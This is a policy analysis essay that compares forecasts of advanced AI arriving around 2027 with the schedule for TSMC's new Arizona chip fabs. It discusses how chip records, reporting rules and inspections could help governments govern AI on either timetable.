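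The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the most important advances in AI to come before most of the new American capacity opens. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

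| Year | AI Futures Project | Planned US production |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI able to replace the best AI researchers | TSMC's 3-nanometer chips, from the third quarter |
| 2028 | | First CoWoS packaging; first HBM plants; Intel's 14A |
| 2029 | US–China agreement, in a recommended scenario | TSMC's own CoWoS packaging; 2-nanometer chips by the end of the year |
| 2030 and later | | Most of TSMC's remaining Arizona fabs |

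The second Arizona fab will probably come too late to affect AI in 2027. If TSMC starts wafers there on July 1, it will finish them around the end of September. The first accelerators will then go on sale in mid-December, and buyers will still have to install them.

If the forecast is right, any rules for these systems will have to work with chips already in data centers or made in Taiwan. Governments could require data center owners to report large training runs, or ask TSMC for its production records. CNAS (2026) finds that AI company leaders consistently name AI chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on their growth, so decisions about who gets TSMC's chips could affect the pace of AI within months. Even the Chip Security Act might be too slow, since Commerce would have a year to write its rules.

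American fabs could still matter after 2027. AI systems that do research need more chips to do more work, so controlling new supply could still limit how fast they advance. Fabs would also be part of any long-term agreement. *AI 2040*, a scenario depicting what the AI Futures Project recommends, has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors would need access to Arizona's fabs for most of that time.

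The forecast could easily be wrong, given how quickly it has changed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its earlier scenario, AI 2027. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, five months ahead of that scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. They relied mainly on a single report about Anthropic and warned that their rushed analysis might contain errors.

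If such AI arrives in the mid-2030s instead, the United States will probably have several additional advanced fabs, its own packaging and memory plants, and time to pass laws about them. But a longer wait would also give algorithms more time to improve and China more time to build its own supply chain, so control over chips might no longer give governments much control over AI.

Asking TSMC for records now makes sense on either timetable. The records would help governments find chips in 2027, and inspectors could still use them years later to look for missing chips.
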